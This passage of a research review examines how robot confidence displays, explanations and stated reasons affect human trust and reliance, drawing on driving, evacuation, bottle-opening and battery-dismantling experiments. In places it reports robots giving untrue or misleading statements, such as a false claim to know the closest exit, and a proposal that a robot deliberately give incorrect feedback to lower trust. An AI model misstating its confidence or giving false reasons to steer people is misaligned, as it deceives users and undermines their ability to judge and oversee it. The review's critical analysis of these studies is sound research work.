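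Sixty-seven of the students saw a label on each recommendation showing whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and the other 64 saw no labels. The researchers told students in training that "somewhat" meant 60% and "highly" meant 90%, and the Recommender was right at about those rates. The two labels were equally common, so the advice was right 75% of the time overall.

The fuller display improved students' sensitivity (d′), sped up their correct decisions and reduced their workload. The labels had no overall effect on any of these measures, or on trust, response bias or the rejection of wrong advice.

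The labels did affect students' decisions. When the Recommender's advice was labelled only "somewhat" confident, students rejected more of it, both wrong and right, took longer to decide and found the work harder. Their bias towards agreement was much weaker than on "highly" confident missions, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, was not significantly different. The gains from rejecting wrong advice and the losses from rejecting right advice roughly cancelled out.

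The shift towards rejection was about the same with either display. The researchers had hoped that a "somewhat" label would prompt students to examine the Recommender's calculations, making the fuller display most useful when the advice was most doubtful, but they found no sign of this.

The labels may have failed because they gave students little useful information. A student with no opinion of their own should still accept advice that is right 60% of the time, because that is above the 50% threshold. The table compares two simple strategies for the pilots and the students. It assumes that high and low confidence are equally common and that anyone who rejects wrong advice makes the right choice.

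| | Advice right at high confidence | Advice right at low confidence | Correct decisions per 100 if people accept everything | Correct decisions per 100 if they reject low-confidence advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots (2006) | 89% | 25% | 57 | 82 |
| Students (2024) | 90% | 60% | 75 | 65 |

The pilots' strategy would have made the students worse off. A label could still help students with close calls by making them slightly more willing to reject doubtful advice when the map gave them reason to, but the benefit would be small. For a student with a d′ of 1.5 who always used the best possible cut-off, the signal detection model predicts about 82 correct decisions per 100 without labels and 85 with them.

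The same labels would be more useful if wrong advice were more dangerous. If accepting wrong advice did twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, people should accept advice only when it is more than 67% likely to be right. People with no other evidence should then reject "somewhat" confident advice. Counting each rejection of right advice as one unit of harm, this would reduce the total over 100 missions from 50 to 40. The experiment therefore shows only that confidence labels can be useless when both errors are equally harmful and even low-confidence advice is usually right.

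Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley, in 2017 and 2019, had people judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an automated aid. The aid expressed its certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1, but none of these improved how people used it. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people who were also doing a second task responded better to alarms with several levels of likelihood than to alarms that were either on or off. The 2024 researchers suggest that people depend more on confidence information when they have less time to check the advice themselves.

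### Confidence reports with nothing behind them

Confidence information could help the pilots and the students only because it was somewhat related to the quality of the advice. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) also tested reports that had no such relationship. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could steer the robot, let it drive itself or abort the task, and they could switch between steering and self-driving at any time. Driving into a crater ended the task. Debris could knock the robot off course, but only when it was driving itself.

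Before each task, the robot simulated its route 100 times, with a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for falling into a crater. It compared the good results with the bad ones to choose one of five confidence labels, from "very bad" to "very good". Some people saw these labels, while others saw labels chosen at random. Nobody knew which kind they had. Everyone also did a set of tasks without labels.

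Significantly fewer tasks ended in a crater with informed labels than with no labels. People also aborted more tasks when they saw a label, which may explain some of this improvement. They lost 3 bonus points for aborting and 5 for a crater, so aborting was better than leaving the robot to drive if the robot had more than a 60% chance of failing.

Informed labels raised trust only slightly, and the difference was not significant. Conlon and colleagues measured trust with the reliable and capable subscales of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. The robot's driving had a much larger effect. People whose robot drove competently rated it about one standard deviation higher than people whose robot often moved at random. The statistical tests appear to treat repeated results from the same person as independent, which would make all these differences look more certain than they are.

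People steered more when the robot's confidence was labeled "bad" or "very bad" and left more of the driving to the robot when it was labeled "fair" or better. They tended to do this whether or not the labels were accurate. So they were responding to the content of the labels rather than treating any label as a sign of competence, but they had not learned whether the labels were reliable. They had little chance to learn this, because each set contained only four tasks. The students in the 2024 experiment had 200 missions, with feedback after each.

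*How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, also used confidence figures that couldn't help people spot mistakes. Participants guided a robot through a damaged building in the online game platform Roblox and decided what help each victim needed: none, a first-aid kit, a medical team or evacuation. An experimenter secretly played the robot, which recommended one of these options and was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence also averaged 70%, but Wolff randomised the figure for each victim. To catch a mistake, participants had to notice something in the surroundings, such as fire or dust, that the robot had not taken into account.

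The thesis's abstract reports higher trust with confidence figures, but the difference was small and not significant. Average trust was 5.34 with figures and 5.20 without them in the first mission, and 5.14 and 5.09 in the second. Participants followed 70% to 72% of the robot's recommendations in every condition. Wolff concludes that their reliance was well calibrated because the robot was right 70% of the time. But as with the cadets who worked with the scout robot, a matching percentage doesn't show that people followed the right recommendations.

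Wolff's experiment is more useful as a test of whether confidence figures inflate reliance. If people took any figure as a sign of competence, they should have followed more advice when they saw one. They followed only about two percentage points more, which could easily be due to chance. But the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and participants already knew that the robot was right 70% of the time.

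An unplanned analysis in the thesis suggests that the effect of confidence figures on trust may depend on whether the robot's messages are graphics or text. Trust averaged 5.55 with the figures and 4.80 without them among people who received graphics, but 4.82 with them and 5.56 without them among people who received text. These groups were small and the second mission turned out harder than the first, so the result needs a planned test before anyone relies on it.

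How a robot words its confidence can also affect how much people trust it. In *Expressions of robot confidence and their effect on trust and acceptance* (2021), 26 people played a shell game, guessing which of several shells hid an object, and a humanoid robot called Milo recommended an answer. How confident Milo sounded affected whether people accepted its recommendation, and they were more likely to trust it when it gave a percentage, such as "95%", than when it said it was "very" confident. They trusted the robot whether or not its advice improved their results.

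A percentage is more useful than "very sure" to someone who wants to compare the robot's confidence with a threshold. But a percentage also sounds calculated, so people may give it more weight even if the robot has calculated nothing. A robot that speaks through a language model can produce either phrase, regardless of how likely it is to be right.

A robot can calculate its confidence carefully and still produce a misleading figure. Conlon's robot ran its simulations with the exact rules of its grid, whereas Draper, an engineering company in Massachusetts, describes research by Aastha Acharya on robots that calculate their confidence using a model of the world learned from data. If that model is wrong about a situation, the robot may be highly confident and mistaken, much like the scout robot with its broken camera. Draper's news release emphasises that people find it easier to trust a robot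 that assesses itself. Since Conlon's participants also followed random assessments, that would be an advantage only if the robot's assessments were accurate.

### Sharing control with a robot that signals its confidence

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied people who had to keep deciding whether to steer a robot themselves or let it drive. The robot's reliability dropped at different points in the run, and some people saw an indicator of its confidence. According to *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, operators also had to follow the correct path, avoid obstacles, finish quickly and do secondary tasks. Their pay depended on how well they did.

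Desai and colleagues asked for trust ratings during the run as well as at the end. Early drops in reliability damaged trust, but this damage did not show up in the final ratings. Trust also responded slowly when the robot's performance changed.

Yanco reports that the indicator helped people divide control with the robot better and made no difference to their trust in it, but that they also switched modes more often and had a higher workload. The project's final report, on the grants database Grantome, also mentions the extra workload but says that status feedback can improve trust.

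Inertia is one possible explanation for why behaviour changed but trust did not. An operator can take the controls as soon as the indicator shows low confidence, even if their general opinion of the robot has hardly changed. A trust questionnaire would not detect this benefit.

However, the 16 people who saw the indicator were 22 years old on average, while the 12 who didn't were 37. Younger operators may switch modes more readily with or without an indicator, so age could have affected the comparison. The 16 were also split between two types of indicator, so only eight people used each.

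*Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013), from the same project, describes ways to measure how closely an operator's trust follows the robot's performance from moment to moment. This comes close to the definition of calibrated trust, but trust takes time to adjust. Immediately after a failure, an operator whose trust is still falling would appear to overtrust the robot, even if they had already taken control.

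Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing, which should reduce the extra workload. Operators would also be reassured when they see no warning. That is safe if the robot can detect its own failures, but if it misses a fault, the operator would see the same blank indicator as when the robot is working well.

### Uncertainty displays in cars

Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar problem, and they may also be looking at something else when they need to take over. In 2013, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath tested a schematic face that looked uncertain when the car was in an unclear situation. Drivers who saw it kept a longer time to collision, the time left before a crash if nobody changes course or speed. Also in 2013, Helldin and co-workers used seven bars to show the car's level of certainty. Drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road but still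 took over faster when necessary. Calibration should produce this pattern, because drivers can safely attend to other things while the automation is working well.

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) tested a display based on a heartbeat. In a simulator, 34 drivers searched for targets on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway through fog of varying density. Fog can interfere with a real car's laser sensors. Drivers who had the display saw its heart rate rise from 50 beats per minute in clear conditions to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second at each increase.

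Near the end of the main drive, the car signaled the driver to take over seven seconds before a collision. Kunze and colleagues found that drivers with the heartbeat display were more aware of the situation beforehand and took over more safely. They also changed where they looked as the level of uncertainty changed. Because the car signaled every driver to take over, the experiment tested how ready drivers were rather than whether they could decide for themselves when to take over. The eye-tracking results are therefore the better evidence of calibration, because they show that drivers supervised the car more closely when it was less reliable.

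The display also increased workload and interfered with the search task. Some interference is desirable, because drivers in thick fog should spend less time on a tablet, but monitoring the display also took attention. In his doctoral thesis, Kunze (2019) replaced it with one that drivers could notice from the corner of their eye, which reduced how often they glanced at it and how much effort they reported.

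A heart rate of 110 shows that the car is less certain than at 80, but not how likely it is to fail. A driver therefore can't compare it with a threshold and has to learn from experience which heart rate calls for action. This may matter less in a car than with a single recommendation, because a driver can respond gradually, first by looking up from the tablet and then by taking hold of the wheel.

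More recent research has tested warnings that come shortly before a request to take over. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) showed 60 people simulated drives online, with varying traffic and distractions. (This is Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze who designed the heartbeat display.) When the car gave an early alert that it was uncertain, participants felt better prepared and better understood why it requested a takeover. The alert also weakened the influence of trust, fatigue and stress. It helped heavily distracted participants a little, but they still found it hard to switch tasks.

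If trust has less influence on how people respond, a driver who trusts the car too much may still react in time. But the benefits Tekkesinoglu and Kunze report for notice time and preparedness are ratings, and people may feel prepared without taking over any more safely. A three-day study by Jansen, Colley and colleagues, published in 2025, has the same limitation. Fifty people watched driving videos each morning and evening, with displays of how certain an automated vehicle was about the pedestrians and vehicles it had detected and about what the pedestrians would do next. Viewers could rate their trust and sense of safety, but they could not take the wheel.

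## Emergency guide robots that give a reason to follow them

People leaving a burning building have no time to study a gauge, so researchers have tested short messages for evacuation robots, such as a claim to know the closest exit. In the best-known experiment with such a robot, however, the robot gave no reasons.

### A staged fire alarm

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a wheeled robot led volunteers to a meeting room at Georgia Tech. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led 13 of the 26 people in the main experiment straight there. The other 13 saw it navigate badly, for instance by entering the wrong room and circling twice.

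Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Nobody had told the volunteers to expect an emergency. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead go back to the front door they had come in through, which had exit signs.

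All 26 followed the robot, but that total leaves out four people. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 started, two never left the room and the researchers removed two more. A group of 13 is also small. Even if only 80% of people would follow a robot that had just lost its way, all 13 could still do so by chance.

Another 16 people took part in follow-up tests. According to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, five of them met an immobilised robot and six met a robot that gave incorrect guidance during the alarm. The remaining five had seen the robot stop on the way to the meeting room and heard an experimenter say that it was broken. Computerworld reports that all five followed it anyway, and that two people followed the incorrect guidance, which pointed to a dark room with furniture piled inside.

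In an interview with the US broadcaster NPR, *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette says that of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two stood beside it and three went to the front door. Together, these reports imply that four of the five people with the immobilised robot followed it. Of the six whom the robot directed to the dark room, two followed, two stayed beside it and two left by the front door.

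The clearest evidence of overtrust comes from the dark room, where the robot's advice was plainly wrong. In the main experiment, following the robot was not an obvious mistake, because it pointed to a real exit and the smoke was in the hallway that people had come through. Still, it is worrying that the robot's earlier failure made no difference in that experiment.

Some volunteers told the researchers they had followed the robot because of its sign. According to Wagner's slides, people concentrated on the robot and said they trusted it, and few noticed the exit sign. But the volunteers rated the emergency low on realism. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that Robinette's team considered. The volunteers may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment.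 Someone who followed for one of these reasons relied on the robot without necessarily trusting it.

The 2016 experiment can't show whether explanations inflate trust, because every volunteer saw the same sign and pointing arms on the robot.

### Messages that won people back

Robinette's team had expected people to abandon a robot that got lost, because people had done so in simulations. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), people recruited online followed a robot through a virtual office and then had 30 seconds to escape a fire. In the emergency, 71% followed the robot if it had taken an efficient route to the meeting room, compared with only 24% if it had taken a roundabout one.

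Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real danger makes people more willing to trust a robot, partly because they can share the blame with it if things go wrong. The low realism ratings count against this explanation, since people who doubt that there is a fire have little to fear. The exit signs may matter more, because the simulation showed one clearly on the screen, while few people in the real building noticed theirs.

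The 2015 experiment also tested messages from a robot that had led people on a roundabout route. A speech bubble with the words "This exit is closer" got significantly more people to follow the robot again, although a marked exit was about as near. An apology for the slow trip or a promise to be a better guide also worked during the emergency, but made no significant difference straight after the mistake. An empty speech bubble made no significant difference either, so people were responding to the words, even when the words told them nothing about the exits.

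These effects are probably overestimated. The researchers excluded the 29% of participants who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. People who received no message could not fail this check, so it removed inattentive people only from the groups with messages. People who didn't take in the message were presumably less likely to act on it.

### Four messages and a running crowd

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested whether the reason has to be a good one for people to follow the robot. They recruited 240 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and used data from 238. A simulated robot led each person to a meeting room, making a figure eight around some office cubicles on the way. In pilot studies, 64% of people had rated this performance as bad. An emergency then began, and a countdown appeared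 on the screen. A crowd of animated figures ran left while the robot pointed right, towards an exit out of sight.

Each person saw one of four messages. All began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and three went on to give a reason. The no-message group came from an earlier experiment. The researchers tracked people's movements and counted them as following the robot if they ended up in the corridor leading to its exit. The last column of the table is estimated from the published percentages.

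| Reason given | People who followed | Share | Difference from the bare request, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message (earlier experiment) | 7 of 59 | 11.9% | −10 (−24 to +3) |
| Bare request, no reason | 13 of 59 | 22.0% | – |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 | 25.0% | +3 (−12 to +18) |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 | 31.7% | +10 (−6 to +25) |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 | 44.1% | +22 (+6 to +39) |

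Significantly more people followed the robot when it said it was an emergency robot or that it knew the closest exit than when it stayed silent. Saying it knew the closest exit also drew significantly more followers than asking without giving a reason. The empty reason, "because I am a robot", did not differ significantly from any of the alternatives.

Nayyar and colleagues point out that the share of people who followed the robot doubled, from 12% with no message to 25% with the empty reason "because I am a robot." Most of that increase also appeared with the bare request, which gave no reason. Adding the empty reason raised the share by three percentage points, or about two people. An experiment would need roughly 3,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. The paper's abstract presents uninformative messages as effective, but the data support its conclusion,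 which describes their effect as a topic for future work.

The group with no message came from Nayyar and Wagner (2019), *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*. The simulation, robot and crowd were the same, but the people took part at a different time and may have differed from the later groups in other ways. Comparisons among the four messages avoid this problem, so the most secure result is that twice as many people followed the robot when it claimed to know the closest exit as when it only asked them to follow.

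About 47% of people reported that they chose to use the robot's guidance, but only 31% ended up in its corridor, so self-reports alone would have suggested that more people followed it. Some may have changed their minds on the way. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, shows tracks from the earlier experiment in which people seem to set off towards the robot's exit and then turn to follow the crowd.

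### Compliance with no wrong answer

Both exits were equally far away and got people out, so following either the robot or the crowd was not an error. There were no hits or correct rejections to count, so the experiment can't show whether any message changed people's sensitivity. It does show that a relevant reason increases compliance with a robot that has recently performed badly.

More compliance might even save lives. Nayyar and Wagner want robots to draw people away from crowds, because people in crowds tend to head for the same exit and form deadly bottlenecks. An evacuee whom the robot persuaded not to join a crush would have benefited from relying on it, however well or badly it had performed before.

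Some of the trust still seems to have been misplaced. The most persuasive message was untrue, or at best misleading, because neither exit was closer. It also seems to have cancelled the effect of the robot's mistake. In the 2019 experiment, 45% of people followed a silent robot that had made no mistakes, even though the crowd ran the other way. With the closest-exit message, 44% followed a robot that had gone in a figure eight, although the message gave them no evidence that its navigation had improved.

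On the other hand, people may not have thought the figure eight mattered much. When there was no crowd, 60% followed the silent robot that had made the mistake, and 75% followed the faultless one. A robot that takes a silly route and still arrives at the right room may well know where the exits are. A person who had seconds to decide and couldn't see either exit therefore had some reason to believe its claim to know the closest one.

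A test of overtrust would need some runs in which the robot pointed to a blocked exit and people could notice, for instance by seeing smoke in that corridor. If the closest-exit message persuaded as many people to follow the robot in those runs as in the others, it would only have made them more compliant.

### A longer explanation

In a second experiment, Nayyar and colleagues compared the closest-exit message with a much longer one. The longer message told people that there was an emergency in another part of the building, that the robot knew where it was, and that it could use its camera to find the closest unblocked exit. People were no more likely to follow the robot with the longer message (38.6% of 57 people) than with the short one (42.4% of 59).

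If people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, the longer message should have had an advantage, because it credited the robot with training, a camera and knowledge of the emergency. But the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction, and some people may not have read the whole message.

The longer message also added about 7.5 seconds to the time people took to get out. This is a serious delay, given that people who saw the closest-exit message in the first experiment took about 32 seconds in all. However, the paper's statistics for the delay are inconsistent. The reported test value (t = 2.04 with 29 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, not the published 0.004. The delay is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published p-value indicates.

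### Reasons with nothing in them

The wording of "because I am a robot" comes from research on photocopier queues. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had experimenters ask people at a copying machine to let them go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a bare request and 93% agreed if the experimenter added "because I have to make copies". That reason adds no information, since everyone in the queue has to make copies, but it worked almost as well as saying they were in a rush (94%). With 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush.

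Langer and colleagues called such wording placebic, by analogy with a placebo, because it has the form of a reason but contains no relevant information. They proposed that people recognise the familiar pattern of a request followed by a reason and comply without thinking about what the reason means, unless the request is demanding enough to make them stop and think. As *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises the idea, people notice when an explanation is missing, but a placebic one may satisfy them unless something prompts them to look closer.

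This account has had mixed results in replication. Folkes reported four studies in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), three of them at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer people gave way to someone who just didn't want to wait than to someone who felt sick, though people who comply without listening should not care which reason they hear. Two further studies did not reproduce the original pattern.

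Eiband and co-workers tested empty, or "placebic", explanations from a computer in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice with no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Trust ratings were similar for placebic and real explanations. But with about ten people per group, the study could have detected only a very large difference, so the similar ratings are weak evidence that the two build trust equally well.

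A larger set of comparisons from the same year suggests the opposite. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment with three classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw explanations that reflected how the classifier worked, and others saw explanations that didn't. Neither kind raised self-reported trust in any of the classifiers, and the second kind lowered trust in the 76% classifier. If any explanation were enough to raise trust, whatever its content, the second kind should have raised it.

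Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether even real explanations raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people gave an AI system higher trust scores when it explained itself, whether it used pictures, rules or ordinary language. But their scores for propensity to trust also rose. Propensity to trust is supposed to be a general trait, so the questionnaire may have measured something other than their judgement of the system. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations reduced trust in a trustworthy system compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex.

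According to the photocopier account, people should pay attention to what an evacuation robot tells them, and an empty reason should have little effect, because escaping a fire matters far more than waiting for someone to copy 20 pages. That fits the three-percentage-point difference in the simulation. However, Nayyar and colleagues expect people under duress in real emergencies to be more open to placebic information. Both predictions could be right for different people, since fear may make some examine every word and leave others unable to take in more than the tone.

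Wagner's slides suggest that people think about a robot's message rather than comply mindlessly. From simulations with more than 1,600 people, he concludes that messages don't repair trust if they are empty or shown too briefly, and that people have to consider a message consciously for it to work. If he is right, designers should worry more about false reasons that sound relevant, such as a claim to know the closest exit, than about empty ones.

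### Physical robots since 2016

Nayyar and colleagues planned to test their messages with physical robots in the summer of 2020, but postponed the experiment because of COVID-19. Some of the same researchers later ran a large physical evacuation, but they mainly compared individuals with groups, and one design of robot guidance with another. In that study, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), they set off a smoke alarm while 112 people were taking part in what seemed to be another experiment. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95% followed it.

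The 2023 result makes the high rate of following in 2016 look less like a fluke, although it covers people in general, not those who had just seen a robot fail. If 95% of people follow a physical robot anyway, giving them a reason can barely increase compliance, so the useful test is whether a message can stop them from following when the robot is wrong.

The closest thing to a physical test of giving a reason is an experiment by Booth and co-workers (2017), described in Wagner's slides, in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students had recently received a security warning and didn't know they were in an experiment. When the robot had an excuse for coming in, 80% opened the door. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had considered whether it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. People can evidently be dangerously compliant when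 a robot has an excuse, though their awareness of the risk suggests that they were still thinking.

Evacuation researchers have since turned to other questions. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes an attempt to make staged emergencies more convincing without putting anyone at risk. This matters because, according to Wagner's 2021 review, his laboratory's physical experiments had only sometimes confirmed its simulation results. In *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), people escaping along a virtual corridor met four robots coming through it. The researchers varied how the robots made way for people, but not what they said.

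Robinette told NPR that a robot should let people know when it might not be working perfectly. Whether that warning helps may depend on its timing. All five people who heard before the alarm that the robot had broken down still followed it, and in the 2015 simulation, apologies and promises changed people's choices only when made during the emergency. The Christian Science Monitor quotes Robinette's team as saying that the only way they found to stop people following the robot in 2016 was to have it make errors during the emergency. These findings are a reason to have a robot repeat any fault warning when people must choose an exit.

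## What an explanation says and the form it takes

The evacuation robots used sentences that researchers had written in advance. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that could show people the calculations behind its movements, and tested which calculations raised trust when shown. The robot's task was to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps that have to be pushed or pinched before they turn. A video of the robot doesn't show how hard the gripper presses on a cap, which is part of what makes an attempt succeed or fail.

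### How the robot chose its next action

The robot learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. One program, the planner, learned the order in which actions such as grasping, pushing, twisting and pulling tend to occur. A second program, the force model, learned to predict a person's next action from the forces on their hand. Because a gripper's force readings differ from a hand's, this program first converts the robot's readings into their human equivalent.

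The robot then chose the most probable action given both its earlier actions and the forces it was sensing. In an example from the paper, the planner alone gives pushing a 60% chance after a grasp and pinching a 40% chance. The sensor readings make pinching about twice as likely as pushing, so the robot pinches. Over 31 attempts at each of five bottles, the robot succeeded significantly more often with both programs together than with either one alone. Neither program on its own was significantly better than the other.

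### Four ways to explain the same two attempts

Edmonds and colleagues showed 150 students the same two videos, one in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. A fifth of the students saw only the videos. A second group also saw a plan panel, a live diagram of the planner's decisions. A third group instead saw a force panel, which showed the gripper's palm turning from green to red as the force increased. A fourth group saw both panels. The last group read a short summary after each video, for example that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times.

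The students rated how far they trusted the robot to be able to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new, successful attempt without any explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues give these averages:

| What students saw | Trust (0–100) | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
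| Videos only | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| With text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| With force panel | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| With plan panel | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| With both panels | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The plan panel significantly raised trust and improved predictions, with or without the force panel. The force panel alone did neither. The text summary significantly improved predictions but did not change trust, so students could understand the robot better without trusting it more. This counts against the researchers' decision to treat correct predictions as a second measure of trust, since a person could correctly predict that a robot will always drop the bottle and not trust it.

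The students had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment can't show whether the plan panel calibrated their trust. The panel raised trust by 10 points, even though everyone had seen the same record of one success and one failure. The students were rating the robot's ability, and a robot that sometimes fails can still have the ability to open a bottle. If a rating of 82 meant an 82% chance of success, it would be far too high for a robot that had succeeded in one attempt out of two.

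### Why the best explainer need not be the best performer

The force model made the robot more successful, but adding its panel to the plan panel raised trust by less than one point. A robot can use any reading that is related to success, even if it means nothing to a person. Viewers already know the words "push" and "twist", but they have to work out what a red palm implies. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the forces were too tedious to follow, and that the plan panel made viewers feel that the robot was making rational decisions. If that is why trust rose, people partly took the plan panel as a sign of competence.

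The test also favoured the plan panel, because students had to predict actions and the panel displayed them. A question about whether the cap would come loose might have favoured the force panel. The researchers also excluded 13 students who failed a comprehension test on the force panel, so that panel may help ordinary viewers even less than the table suggests.

The force panel, though less popular than the plan panel, could be more useful to someone who has to step in when the robot fails. The plan panel may show a sensible "push" while the gripper presses too lightly to release the lock. The force panel would show the problem, at least to someone who had learned how much force the cap needs. Edmonds's students predicted only a successful attempt, so they never had to foresee a failure.

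### Explaining a surprise or a mistake

An explanation may matter most when a robot does something unexpected. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) trained 82 people to expect a robot to follow a certain path in a virtual military mission. During the mission, the robot left that path. Only some participants received regular updates on what it was doing and why. For half the participants, the result was better than the original plan would have produced, and for the other half it was worse.

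Trust fell when the robot left the path without an explanation, but stayed level when it gave one, and people's workload didn't increase. The outcome affected trust in much the same way whether or not the robot had explained itself. People saw the detour before they knew how it would turn out, and the explanation seems to have supported trust as much before a bad result as before a good one. The explanation didn't necessarily inflate trust, since a sound decision can end badly. To test for inflation, an experimenter would have to make the robot leave the path for a poor reason and see whether the explanation still kept trust level.

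LeMasurier (2024) compared robots that predicted a problem and explained it in advance with robots that explained a failure afterwards. People trusted the first kind more and found its explanations more timely and easier to understand. An early explanation gives people time to help, so the extra trust may be deserved. This depends on the predictions being right, because frequent false warnings would waste helpers' time and lead them to ignore the robot.

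In *Transparency in HRI* by Nesset, Robb and colleagues (2021), a hospital robot assessed people playing suspected Covid-19 patients and sometimes made errors. How much the errors affected trust depended on how transparent the robot was. People also made better-informed decisions about their health when transparency was high, which is more encouraging than a higher trust score. But patients can catch only some kinds of mistakes. They would notice if the robot repeated back a symptom they had never mentioned, but most couldn't spot a faulty medical judgement based on the right symptoms.

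### Telling people what to expect

Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, measured how willing people were to leave a robot unwatched. Sixty people played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a map divided into squares. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as one with a comet. Half also learned that the robot's program was meant to avoid those squares. Each person watched three runs, and the robot entered one of those squares in two of them.

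On the first two maps, people who had received the explanation pressed more keys in the game and lost less often. By the third map, the others had caught up. Everyone could detect the robot's errors, since they knew which squares to watch, and those with the explanation reported errors just as quickly as the others. They could therefore pay more attention to their own task without missing the robot's mistakes. The evidence for this benefit is thin. The pattern across the three maps was significant, but the differences on individual maps were not. Everyone also saw the maps in the same order, so the others may have caught up only because the third map was different.

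The explanation had no clear effect on trust ratings. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that questionnaires miss subtle changes. They also state in their introduction that the surveys did not register the robot's errors, but in their results, ratings of trust, reliability and dependability all fell sharply after an error. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022), which also used a Covid-19 triage scenario, found that a single question could detect a distinct break in trust about as well as two longer questionnaires. So people probably shifted their attention without changing their opinion of the robot much.

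The explanation was wrong in two out of three runs, because the robot entered squares it was supposed to avoid. But it gave people a standard for judging the robot. Without it, the robot crossing a comet was just something to report. Malfunction ratings were highest among people who had received the explanation and then seen an error.

### "I can" and "I cannot"

False statements about a robot's ability are harder to use well. Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, had 32 people dismantle car batteries with a virtual robot arm, which they saw through a headset. The person put each battery in place and told the robot which screws to loosen. One version of the robot succeeded with every screw, while the other failed with rusty ones and eventually struck a battery, causing a simulated explosion.

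In the second part of the experiment, the robot announced "I can" or "I cannot" before each rusty screw. Half the participants worked with a reliable robot, whose announcements were all true, and half with an unreliable one, whose announcements were all false. The table shows how much participants trusted their robot on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No announcements | True announcements | False announcements |
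|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable robot | 5.81 | 5.62 | 4.50 |
| Unreliable robot | 3.25 | 4.88 | 4.19 |
| Difference | 2.56 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

A true "I cannot" significantly raised trust in the unreliable robot. For the reliable robot, a true "I can" made no significant difference to trust, while a false "I cannot" significantly lowered it. People also trusted the unreliable robot more when it falsely said "I can" than when it said nothing, but that difference could be due to chance. The runs without announcements always came first, so people may also have become used to the failures by the time they heard announcements.

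Silence produced by far the largest difference in trust between the good robot and the bad one, so it would have worked best if calibration only meant trusting the good robot more. But as with the scout robot's confidence figures, higher trust in a robot that announces its failures is reasonable if people can act on the warning. In this experiment they couldn't, because they had to tell the robot to go ahead even after it had said "I cannot", so the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

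People could see whether each announcement had been right as soon as the robot tried the screw. They could also have learned to use the false ones, since an "I can" that always precedes failure is as informative as a true warning. Alhaji and colleagues propose that a robot could deliberately give incorrect feedback to lower trust that has grown too high. This would be self-defeating in practice, because occasional false warnings would make people reject good work and weaken the connection between warnings and failures that makes true warnings useful.

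### When the robot contradicts a memory

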